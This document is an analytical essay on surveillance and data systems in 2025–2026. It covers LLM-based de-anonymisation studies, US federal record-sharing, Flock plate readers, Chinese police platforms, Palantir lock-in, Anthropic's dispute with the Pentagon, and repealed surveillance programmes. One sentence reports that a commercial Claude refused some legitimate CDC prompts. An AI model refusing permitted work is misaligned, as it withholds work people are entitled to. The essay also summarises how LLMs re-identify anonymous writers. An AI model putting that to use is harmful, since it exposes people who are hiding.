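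The test subjects also weren't trying to hide their identities. Someone who puts a LinkedIn address on a forum profile has little reason to disguise where they work, whereas a dissident may invent a city and a profession, so the results probably overstate success against people who are hiding. But careful people may misjudge what gives them away. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans to judge what an LLM could infer from short texts, and they did only slightly better than chance. Leaving out biographical details may not be enough, since Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, could pick out anonymised reviews by the same author from tens of thousands of texts with accuracy well above chance. People who become more careful also can't change posts that someone has already stored.

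None of these experiments used camera footage or plate-reader records, so their percentages don't apply to those systems. Location records may have been revealing even without newer AI. Lermen and colleagues cite a 2013 finding that four points in place and time are enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile-phone dataset.

### Deletion and copies

Publishers can make text safer before releasing it. After ordinary redaction, which masks names and places, at least one model could still name the speaker in 85% of Wen and Li's 143 interviews. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) instead had an LLM rewrite the risky details in vaguer terms. They tested this on 53 of the Anthropic interviews that AI agents had previously linked to particular people. Agents could then identify zero to seven of the speakers, compared with 26 to 40 after ordinary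 redaction, and the text kept roughly three-quarters of the information that researchers might want. These results cover only the three models that did the searching, and a publisher can't recall released text if a better model later defeats the rewriting.

Restricting access to the data has a similar weakness, because every future holder has to keep the restrictions in place. Deletion is the only complete remedy for data already collected, since it doesn't require predicting what later models can do or who will run them. But the data has to be deleted before someone uses a better model to extract names from it, because erasing the original text afterwards won't erase the extracted names. This is one argument for short retention periods.

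Even timely deletion works only if it reaches every copy. AOL withdrew its search logs within days, yet Ko and colleagues could still analyse them in 2026. The Reddit comments that Lermen and colleagues split in two came from public archives outside Reddit, which may keep a copy of an old comment after the user deletes it from the site. If a deletion order has an independent 90% chance of reaching each of ten copies, it has only about a 35% chance of removing them all.

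A trained model can also retain part of what a deleted page contained. With web search off, three of the models Wen and Li tested still named 15% to 28% of the speakers from what they had learned in training. Footage that a police force keeps on its own servers is much easier to erase completely than a public post, if nobody has already shared it with another agency or a supplier.

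## Surveillance and data systems in use in 2025 and 2026

The experiments on anonymous writers used public posts and old research datasets. Governments hold tax returns, benefit claims, police files and records of vehicle movements, mostly with names already attached, so they need to link records more than they need to guess identities. In 2025 and 2026, US federal agencies were adding links between records while some American cities were cutting them. Arguments about these systems often fail to distinguish what is operating from what an official has ordered or what critics suspect.

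### Merging US federal records

The United States has no national population register. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) records people's incomes and addresses, the Social Security Administration records their dates of birth and death, and state agencies keep lists of who receives food aid or Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Incompatible computers and the law both helped to keep these files apart. Under the Privacy Act of 1974, an agency generally needs a person's consent before it passes their record to another agency, though there are many exceptions, including any "routine use" the agency has announced in advance. A separate, stricter law protects tax records.

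On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. He told agency heads to share and consolidate unclassified records across agencies, to give officials he designated access to them, and to obtain "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money. An executive order can't override a statute, so opponents challenged the resulting data links between agencies and programmes in court one at a time.

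In April 2025 the IRS agreed to give taxpayers' addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE asked about roughly 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied addresses for about 47,000 of them, fewer than 4%. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly stopped further sharing in November. In February 2026 she found that the IRS had broken the law more than 42,000 times by giving out addresses when ICE had not first supplied a proper address of its own. That address lets the IRS check that both agencies mean the same person. By the time of her finding, ICE had held the addresses for six months. In a separate case that month, an appeals court declined to block the agreement itself.

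Health officials gave immigration authorities access to Medicaid enrolment data in the summer of 2025, and a group of states sued. Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the sharing in August, then ruled in late December that ICE could have basic details such as addresses and immigration status but not medical records. Sharing only part of a person's record in this way is possible only if the database keeps the fields separate enough to release some without the others.

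The most far-reaching link between government databases is probably in SAVE, a system agencies originally used to check one immigrant's status at a time. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security connected it to Social Security records and let state officials upload whole voter lists. Texas ran more than 18 million voters through it and in October 2025 announced 2,724 "potential noncitizens". County officials then found that some had already shown proof of citizenship. On a list of 18 million, an error rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly flag 1,800 people.

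The government argues that it should merge records because separate ones let people cheat. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated in 2024 that fraud costs the government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. Matching records can catch some of it. When the Treasury gained access to Social Security's full list of deaths, it prevented or recovered $31 million in improper payments in five months. That is a substantial sum from a single link, but at that rate it comes to about 0.03% of the lower fraud estimate per year. The Treasury also needed very little data. Checking whether a pensioner has died requires only a yes or no answer, and no one's address needs to be sent to ICE. Fraud is therefore a much better argument for many narrow links like this one than for pooling whole files.

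The documented systems link pairs of agencies. Critics fear a single database on everyone in the country. Press reports in spring 2025 described work toward one, and Palantir, the data company whose software several agencies use, denied building it. The difference between linked and merged databases may matter less than it seems, because most of the files contain Social Security numbers. An official who can search ten databases by the same number can assemble nearly the same profile as one who searches a merged file. Separate links are still easier for a court to cut, as Judges Kollar-Kotelly and Chhabria did.

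Courts find it harder to control data once it has been copied. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let staff from DOGE, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk first led, see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. In January 2026 the Justice Department told the trial court that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved, and that the agency could not determine what was on it.

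### Plate readers, and the cities that left

Flock Safety, founded in Atlanta in 2017, is the best-known American supplier of licence-plate readers. Its roadside cameras record each passing car's plate, time and place, and officers can search the records or receive an alert when a wanted car passes. The Tom's Hardware article *Police Chief physically unplugs Flock cameras after the company ignores contract cancellation* notes that Flock's AI also identifies vehicles by stickers, paint colour, make and model. It also cites reports of police stopping drivers because an algorithm had flagged their travel history as "suspicious".

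In 2025 the company claimed more than 5,000 police agencies as customers and about 20 billion plate reads a month. The country has roughly 290 million registered vehicles, so that would be about 70 reads per vehicle each month. The number of cameras is less certain. Tom's Hardware puts it at over 300,000 without giving a source, but when a Texas sheriff's office searched the national network in May 2025, the search covered about 83,000.

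404 Media, a technology news site, reported that in that search a deputy had used cameras in states where abortion is legal to look for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said that her family feared for her safety, but records that emerged later showed that his deputies had opened a death investigation. The owners of the cameras outside Texas had agreed to share access in general, but none had agreed to that particular search.

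Federal access works in a similar way. 404 Media found that local officers had run searches for immigration enforcement. In August 2025, Flock acknowledged that it had run pilot projects with Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations, which it then paused. Flock says that each customer owns its data and decides who may search it, and that it has no contract with ICE. Even if this is true, an ICE agent can still get results by asking a willing local officer to search for a plate.

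Concern about immigration enforcement drove many of the cancellations. *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026) reports that the ACLU had counted more than 55 localities that left Flock in the year to July 2026. *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (TechSpot, 2026) gives a larger count from Secure Justice, a campaign group in Oakland, of 214 cities and counties since 2021, including 90 in August 2026 alone. Both counts come from opponents of the cameras and neither subtracts new customers, so they can't show whether the network was shrinking. If Flock still had about 5,000 customers, 214 departures would equal around 4% of that number.

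Cities gave varied reasons for ending their contracts. Fox 7 Austin's *City of Taylor terminates contract with Flock Safety* reports that police in Taylor, Texas, found the city's eight license plate readers far less useful for solving crime than they had expected. KSHB's *Excelsior Springs City Council votes unanimously to end the city’s contract* reports that the Missouri council acted after residents complained at a town hall in September 2026. The state's governor issued an order on the use of plate readers the next day, and that week Senator Josh Hawley invited the plate reader companies' chief executives to testify before Congress.

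In Perris, California, a council majority suspended the city's Flock camera contract even though the police valued the system. The 2024 contract covered 104 cameras for roughly $650,000, or about $6,250 a camera. KVCR's *Perris council votes to suspend a two year, $615,000 contract with Flock* (2026) reports that the sheriff's department warned of "significant investigative delays" without the cameras, and that vehicle theft had fallen 60% since 2022. The cameras can't explain all of that fall, since the council approved them only in March 2024 and vehicle theft also dropped sharply across the country after 2023. The mayor insisted that the system was not an immigration tool. One councilmember who voted for suspension said he wanted safeguards first, and one who voted against it asked whether the council was ready to face future victims of crime.

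The departures may be self-reinforcing. Taylor's police chief gave "its discontinued use in other departments" as one of his reasons. Arthur's increasing returns should also work in reverse, so that each departure gives the remaining members less reason to stay. Ninety departures in one month would be consistent with that, but also with ninety councils each reacting to the same news.

Leaving Flock was cheap compared with leaving most public systems. Customers usually pay a subscription, Flock owns the cameras, and its standard retention period is 30 days, so a city has no archive to move and no equipment to write off. Cities had more trouble with the cameras themselves. The council in Plymouth, Minnesota, voted to leave on 22 September 2026, after police there had mistakenly stopped a motoring journalist because of an administrative error made in California. The city closed its officers'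 accounts the next morning and notified the company. Tom's Hardware reports that after more than a week without a reply from Flock's headquarters, the police chief had staff disconnect the power cords to be sure that the cameras weren't recording. Feder (2026), the journalist who was stopped, wrote in *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* that a month after the cancellation Flock still wouldn't say when it would remove the cameras. In nearby Dayton, which had paused its programme, the company replaced two cameras after the police had told it not to.

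A city that ends its contract may still have the supplier's sensors on its poles. To know that they are off, it has to trust the supplier or disconnect them. Leaving Flock also does not always mean giving up plate readers. Taylor's chief said that the city might try them again if somebody addressed his concerns about data security.

### China's cameras and the gaps between them

The usual figure for China comes from the research firm IHS Markit, which forecast in 2019 that the world would have a billion surveillance cameras by the end of 2021, more than half of them in China. This market forecast included cameras in shops and offices that the police don't run. IHS Markit also estimated that in 2018 China had one camera for every 4.1 people and the United States one for every 4.6. The two countries differed much more in who could access the footage than in the number of cameras per person.

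Chinese police programmes tried to link cameras. Skynet covered cities, and Sharp Eyes, which began in 2015, extended coverage to villages, with the goal of covering all important public places by 2020. A 2022 New York Times investigation of more than 100,000 government bidding documents found that police in Fujian province estimated they held 2.5 billion facial images at any time. The most complete integration that outsiders have documented is in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app there in 2019 and showed that it used data from checkpoints, cameras and personal records, and flagged people for investigation for behaviour as ordinary as using too much electricity.

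Elsewhere, government databases are less well linked. Chen and Greitens (2022), in *Information Capacity and Social Order*, found that rivalry between departments hindered Chinese local governments' efforts to integrate their data. A bureau that shares its records gives up influence and may take the blame if they leak. Officials complain of "information islands" in much the same terms as Trump's order uses for silos. Where police did pool data, they created a large target for hackers. In 2022 a hacker offered for sale what he said were Shanghai police records on a billion people, and reporters who telephoned some of those listed confirmed their details.

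Tenders and leaked files show what Chinese police bought or wanted, but they reveal much less about which systems work day to day. A police station may have a contract for a platform that nobody there has learned to use. The contracts in the *AI-tocracy* study end in 2019. *The Party's AI*, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute in 2025, reports that Chinese authorities have since begun adding large language models to their systems. These models could make it easier to combine some departments' data because they can read files in incompatible formats, though one department would still have to give its files to the other.

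### What a buyer would have to replace

Flock's customers could leave quickly because they had built little on top of it, but other agencies have built a great deal on their suppliers' software. ICE has used Palantir for its case-management system since 2014. In April 2025 it awarded Palantir about $30 million more for ImmigrationOS, a system to help choose whom to deport and track whether they leave. ICE justified skipping a competition partly by saying that no other company could deliver in time and that Palantir had built up deep knowledge of the agency. This comes close to officially acknowledging lock-in, though an agency that prefers a supplier also has a motive to call it irreplaceable.

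Palantir's role in the English health service began in March 2020 with a £1 contract for a Covid data store. A £23 million contract followed that December. In November 2023 a group of companies led by Palantir won the contract for the Federated Data Platform, which connects hospitals' records of beds, operations and waiting lists, for up to £330 million over seven years. Palantir had to compete for that contract, but by then it had three years' experience with the health service's data, which its rivals lacked.

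The health service controls the data and could take them elsewhere. What it would have to rebuild is everything between the data and the people who use them:

- the connections that bring records in from each hospital's own systems
- the map that says which columns in which tables refer to the same patient, ward or operation
- the screens on which staff plan theatre lists and discharges
- the rules about who may see what, and the logs that show who did
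- the staff's habits

If a hospital has connected 15 systems and each connection takes a technician four weeks to redo, redoing them all would take one person more than a year, not counting the time to rebuild screens. The New York police had a different problem when they replaced Palantir in 2017. BuzzFeed News reported that the department could get its raw data back but was in dispute with the company over getting the analysis in a form that its new software could read.

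AI could lower this cost considerably, since current models are good at writing connectors and translating one data map into another. They can't do much about the steps that need someone's approval. A hospital would still have to check that the new system shows the right allergy for the right patient, and its lawyers would still have to review every new flow of data.

Chinese suppliers create a similar dependence abroad, though more of it comes from equipment and finance. In a 2020 study for the Brookings Institution, Sheena Greitens counted more than 80 countries that had adopted Chinese surveillance platforms. A typical "safe city" package includes cameras, a command centre, software and training, sometimes with a loan from a Chinese bank. Many of the cameras follow common technical standards and would work with another company's software. The command centre is harder to replace, and a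 government that took a loan still owes it after switching off the cameras.

The five layers introduced at the start are in very different states in these systems.

| System | Layers in place | Layers partly in place | What more capable AI would mainly add |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal records | Collection through forms and returns; stored data; action by officers and officials | Links, some of which courts have cut; interpretation, mostly simple matching | Matching people without a shared number; reading case notes and letters |
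| Flock's network | Sensors; 30 days of stored data; links between agencies that opt in; action by police | Interpretation of plates, vehicle features and some travel patterns | Questions in ordinary language; judgements about what a pattern of travel means |
| Chinese police platforms | Sensors; stored data; action by police | Links, uneven outside Xinjiang; interpretation, strongest for faces | Reading across incompatible files; summarising one person's whole record |
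| Palantir's platforms | Links; access to the customer's stored data | Interpretation; action, through task lists for staff | Analysis that staff now do by hand; suggested or automatic decisions |

All of these systems already have stored data, and AI would add most by interpreting it. Agencies usually buy the tools for this from companies, and in 2026 one such company tried to set conditions.

### The dispute over Claude

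Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model that US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were already looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

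In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so the demand no longer applied only to Anthropic.

Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, the use Anthropic was refusing to allow, and that such surveillance is illegal. If so, Anthropic's restriction would not block anything the Pentagon wanted to do. The two positions differ when a use is lawful but still amounts to what many people would call mass surveillance. US intelligence agencies buy commercial data about Americans, as the Office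 of the Director of National Intelligence acknowledged in a report it released in 2023, and some of that data would require a warrant if they collected it directly. Suppose an agency has bought a year of phone location data for a million people. An analyst can study only a handful of them, but a model could summarize everyone's movements. Under "all lawful uses", the government's lawyers would decide whether that was allowed, whereas Anthropic's terms would forbid it even if the lawyers approved. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance of Americans can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

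The Pentagon objected to Anthropic keeping control over military use. Its officials said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its red lines only if the military called to ask in real time. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), which said that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for operations that depend on it. Commanders have good reason not to want a software licence to determine what is permitted in a war. The argument is harder to apply to domestic surveillance, because the people under surveillance aren't party to the contract and may have no other protection if the law is out of date.

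Anthropic's limit was also weaker than either side suggested. Judge Lin's order describes the usage policy as purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce it by technical means and couldn't see what the military typed. Claude's government version scored requests for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. The company also couldn't alter a model or shut it down after delivery. If an office had used Claude to profile Americans, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it.

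A developer can separately restrain a model by training it to refuse certain requests, and those refusals apply wherever the model is used. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude it was using refused some legitimate prompts, which Anthropic then worked to fix. Such refusals don't depend on anyone monitoring the model's use, but they are imprecise. For example, the model may not be able to tell from a request whether a table of phone locations belongs to foreign soldiers or to people in Ohio.

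### Two statutes and two outcomes

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later said that using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a separate court.

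| | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Section 4713, from a 2018 supply-chain law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: designation and Trump's ban blocked | 8 April: request to suspend the designation refused |
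| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Reason for the government's action | Retaliation for public criticism | A dispute about contract terms |

Lin found that the designation had no honest basis in security. The day after Hegseth signed it, the official who had written its justification emailed Anthropic about a new contract to say "we are very close here". The appeals court reached the opposite result without rejecting Lin's reading of the other law, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The majority held that training Claude not to do certain tasks counts as manipulating it, and that what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson,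 warned that the government could now treat any contractor that enforces lawful but unwelcome restrictions as a risk. National Law Review adds that the reasoning could also apply to ordinary features, such as a supplier's ability to push software updates.

In practice, the Pentagon could go on removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the ruling did not bar Claude from the rest of the government. Neither case was necessarily over. After Lin's ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* expected the government to appeal. In the other case, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18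 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

### How replaceable a refusal is

Even if Anthropic won its case completely, the Pentagon wouldn't have to accept its terms. Lin wrote in the March opinion, *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the Pentagon could drop Claude and find a supplier that allowed all lawful uses. Hegseth had told the company that he had "many other vendors" who had never raised its concerns. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge* that OpenAI made its own deal within hours of the ban. That deal apparently had some safeguards, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed them to his staff as "safety theater". An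 agency could also run an open-weight model on its own computers without needing a supplier's permission.

A limit of this kind holds only if every capable supplier keeps to it. Suppose six companies make capable enough models, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all six refuse is only about 26%. If each has a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all six do is under 2%. The designation probably lowers those odds further, because companies now know how much refusing may cost them. Anthropic estimated that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials made a similar point in support of a rehearing. They argued that no developer can promise safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a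 designation.

However, some evidence suggests that a supplier has bargaining power while nobody can match its model. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" while threatening to ban it. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests that switching was a substantial task, and the appeals court accepted that reviewing Claude's uses system by system would have been slow and expensive. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began to deploy it. This bargaining power lasts only until a rival with fewer conditions catches up, and in 2026 the leading models were seldom far apart for long.

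Removing Claude also left every record in place, so any purchased location data, tax addresses or plate reads available to it would be available to the next model. By contrast, as long as Chhabria's ruling on Medicaid stands and ICE obeys it, the agency will not have the medical records of the people the ruling covers, whichever company's model it buys.

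## What happened when governments tried to dismantle such systems

Some governments, courts and legislatures have tried to dismantle surveillance systems by removing the records or the power to collect them. If such systems are locked in, these attempts should usually fail or cost a great deal. Six are documented well enough to test this.

### Britain's identity register

The Identity Cards Act 2006 set up a National Identity Register to hold the fingerprints and personal details of millions of people. The Labour government that had planned the scheme lost office in May 2010, and the new coalition abolished the scheme in the first Home Office bill it passed. In *Queen's Speech*, its outline of that bill, the coalition promised to destroy the data within a month of the law's approval, but this took seven weeks. According to the Home Office press release *National identity register destroyed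 as government consigns ID card scheme to history*, a minister shredded the last of about 500 hard disks at an industrial site in Essex on 10 February 2011. Those disks and 100 back-up tapes had held the details of 15,000 cardholders.

The ID card scheme was cheap to dismantle. *Cancellation of the ID card scheme* (2011), a ministerial statement, put the cost at £375,000 for decommissioning the systems and destroying the data, plus £2.253 million for ending or amending suppliers' contracts. The total is about £175 per cardholder, or 0.3% of the £835 million that the previous government had planned to invest by 2019. The cost was probably low largely because the scheme ended early. With only 15,000 people enrolled, few organisations had any reason to rely on the register. If 40 million people had joined and employers had checked every new recruit against it, destroying the data would have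 been almost as easy, but somebody would have had to replace the checks.

Parts of the UK's identity card scheme survived its repeal. *Repeal of Identity Cards Act 2006*, the opening section of the law that ended the scheme, kept the offences of possessing false identity documents and a power to verify information in passport applications. UK Parliament's summary of the bill notes that identity cards for nationals of countries outside the European Economic Area also continued. Their biometric data had never been on the register, according to the government guidance *Identity cards and new Identity and Passport Service suppliers*, so shredding the disks did not affect it. The same guidance describes five suppliers that the passport agency chose in 2008 and whose contracts the border agency later used for its casework systems.

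The idea of a national identity scheme came back after 14 years when Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a digital one in September 2025, mainly to curb illegal migration. SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026) reports a projected cost of £1.8 billion over three years and a petition against the scheme signed by nearly 3 million people. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a spokesperson for Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, said the money and effort would go to helping with the cost of living instead.

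Work on digital identity continued without the national scheme. By November 2026 the government was building a voluntary system of digital wallets, which are phone apps that store official credentials. Biometric Update's *UK rules out joining EU Digital Identity Wallet* reports that Burnham refused to join the European version. techUK's *Digital ID, a year on* lists the government's wallet, its single login for public services and its rules for private identity companies as still developing. techUK is a trade body that wants this market to grow, but Biometric Update's *UK begins testing DVS for checks at scale* supports its account. It describes a draft code, which Parliament has yet to approve, for public authorities that share information with registered identity companies.

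Destroying the register didn't settle whether Britain would have digital identity, but it made the old system harder to revive. If the government had only shut down the database, a later government could have restarted it with the data still inside. Instead, Starmer had to ask for new money and new data in 2025, which gave opponents a second chance to stop him. The newer system is harder to abolish all at once because it links many public bodies and companies, and there may be no single set of disks to destroy.

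### A promise about contact-tracing data

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020. The app, and later a small token for people without a suitable phone, used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby. Once a user uploaded these records, the health ministry could link them to named people, which decentralised contact-tracing apps did not allow. In June 2020 the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, said the data were purely for contact tracing.

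In January 2021 another minister told Parliament that the police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations. The country's criminal procedure code already let officers demand almost any data they needed, and it made no exception for TraceTogether. Police had tried to use the data in one murder case. By the time the minister spoke, more than three-quarters of residents had joined, many of them because of the promise.

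Within a month Parliament passed a law that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. This was less protection than the minister had promised, but more than the law had previously provided. When the programme ended in February 2023, the government said it had deleted the identifiable data, except for records from the murder case, which it would keep indefinitely in case of legal challenges.

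Deletion was easy partly because the data had one main user, the health ministry, which no longer needed them. Records of encounters from 2020 were also of little use for planning for a later outbreak. The police lost a source they had barely used and kept their general power to demand other kinds of data.

### Europe's retention laws after the court ruling

In 2006, after bombings in Madrid and London, the European Union adopted the Data Retention Directive. It required each member state to pass a law making telephone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Companies had to keep these records for six months to two years, so police could request records from before they suspected someone.

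The EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive in April 2014 because it covered practically the whole population without requiring any connection to a crime. But the ruling did not automatically cancel the national laws. The Swedish company Tele2 announced the next day that it would stop storing the records and erase those it had. The Swedish regulator ordered it to start again, and Tele2 went to court. In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled in that case that national laws also couldn't require general retention to fight crime.

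Countries then went different ways:

- Austria's constitutional court struck down its law in 2014, and the country did not bring back general retention. It later chose a "quick freeze", in which the authorities order a company to preserve particular records after suspicion arises.
- Britain, then still a member, rushed a replacement through Parliament in July 2014. That law had an expiry date at the end of 2016, and its successor, the Investigatory Powers Act, went further by allowing the government to require records of which internet services people connect to.
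- Germany's courts blocked two successive laws, in 2010 and 2017. The coalition that took office in 2025 agreed to try again with a narrower one, under which companies would store internet addresses for three months.
- France kept general retention. A 2020 ruling by the Court of Justice allowed it temporarily when a country faces a serious threat to national security, and the French government has repeatedly declared such a threat.

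Privacy International, a campaign group, reviewed 21 countries in 2017 and concluded that none met the court's standards. The judges had removed the EU-wide obligation in a day, but they could not repeal the national statutes, which numbered more than two dozen. Challenging each new law took a separate case that lasted years. Companies also already had the storage systems, and most keep some of the same records to bill customers. In 2025 the European Commission began consulting on new EU-wide rules.

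### American telephone records

The National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of a large share of telephone calls within the United States and kept them for five years. Like the European records, they showed numbers, times and durations but not what people said. The programme began in secret after the attacks of September 2001, and from 2006 it relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records relevant to an investigation. Edward Snowden, a former contractor, exposed it in June 2013.

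Congress ended bulk collection with the USA Freedom Act of 2015. From that November, telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order naming a specific target, such as a telephone number. It could then collect the records of that number, every number in contact with it, and every number in contact with those. If each telephone has 100 contacts, one target leads to about 10,000 telephones. In 2018 the agency had 11 targets and received 434 million records, including duplicates, or about 39 million per target.

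In 2018 the NSA found that companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. It could not separate them from the rest, so it deleted everything collected under the new system since 2015, and in early 2019 it stopped using the system. The Trump administration nevertheless asked Congress to make the power permanent, in case the agency wanted it again. Congress failed to agree on a renewal, and the power lapsed in March 2020, though investigators could still use it in investigations already under way.

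The telephone companies still had their own records. Under a separate arrangement called Hemisphere, which *The New York Times* revealed in 2013, AT&T staff searched records going back to 1987 on behalf of drug investigators. Senator Ron Wyden said in 2023 that the program was still running under another name. Ending the NSA's collection removed one very large copy of the records and the legal power to rebuild it, but police with a subpoena could still get much of the same information from the telephone companies.

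### Total Information Awareness

Total Information Awareness was a research programme that DARPA, the military research agency, started in 2002. Its managers wanted software that could search travel bookings, card payments and other records for patterns that might reveal a terrorist plot. After a public outcry, Congress banned further spending on it in September 2003, but made an exception, detailed in a classified annex, for tools that agencies would use for foreign intelligence.

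In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that at least two important parts of the system had survived under new names. A prototype of its overall design had become "Basketball", and software to help analysts anticipate attacks had become "Topsail". Both had moved to a research unit based at NSA headquarters, and some of the same contractors still worked on them. This is good evidence that tools and people moved, but it doesn't establish that the NSA ran the programme Congress had feared, using the private records of ordinary Americans.

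Congress also could do nothing about the underlying method, which was using software to find patterns in records. Companies kept improving that software for advertising and fraud detection, and by 2026 an agency could buy far better analysis than DARPA had attempted in 2003. A legislature can stop its agencies from paying for research, but that is weak protection when someone else is likely to do the same research.

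### Section 702 and its expiry dates

A sunset clause makes a legal power expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is a good test of these clauses because it has had one from the start. It lets agencies require American communications companies to hand over the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the overall procedures once a year, but not each target. When a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies get that person's messages too, and they can search for them without a warrant.

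The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that Congress has generally changed the law when renewing it.

| Date | New expiry date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | End of 2012 | Congress created the power |
| December 2012 | End of 2017 | Nothing |
| January 2018, after a stopgap of a few weeks | End of 2023 | Rules for searching the data; a court order for some FBI searches in criminal cases |
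| December 2023 | April 2024 | Nothing; Congress put the extension in the annual defence bill |
| April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | Stricter approval of FBI searches; a ban on collecting messages that merely mention a target; more companies obliged to help; new uses against drug trafficking and for vetting travellers |
| 17 April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | Nothing |
| 30 April 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Nothing |
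| 12 June 2026 | None | The power lapsed |

The 2024 renewal law tightened the rules on searches but widened collection. Goitein (2026), a privacy advocate at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the law let the government compel help from a "dizzying range" of companies and organisations. The number of targets rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025.

The FBI's published count of its searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community. The FBI had introduced stricter internal approval for searches before Congress made it law in 2024. The approaching deadline to renew Section 702 may have encouraged this change, but the counts alone can't show whether it did. The counts may also be incomplete. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court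 Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary from Homeland Security News Wire, describes press reports of a secret court ruling that staff had used filtering tools to pull up Americans' messages without logging these as searches.

### The 2026 deadline

In April 2026 Republican opponents defeated five-year and 18-month extensions of a surveillance power under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress then passed a ten-day stopgap, covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026), and a longer one at the end of the month, covered in KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). The main dispute was whether agents should need a court's approval to search for an American's messages. The House passed an extension to 2029 that left out this requirement but banned a government digital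 currency, and in June the Senate voted 47–52 against considering it. A last short extension failed on 11 June, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported, and the power lapsed the next day.

Opposition to warrantless searches was only part of the reason the surveillance power lapsed. *Senate Democrats Aren't Happy About Trump's Spy Law Ultimatum* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats thought they were on a "glide path" to renewal until President Trump paused Jay Clayton's nomination as intelligence director. *Clayton confirmation as DNI could pave way for extension* (ABC News, 2026) attributes the lapse to senators' concerns about the acting director, Bill Pulte. A dispute over an appointment could end the power only because the law had a sunset clause.

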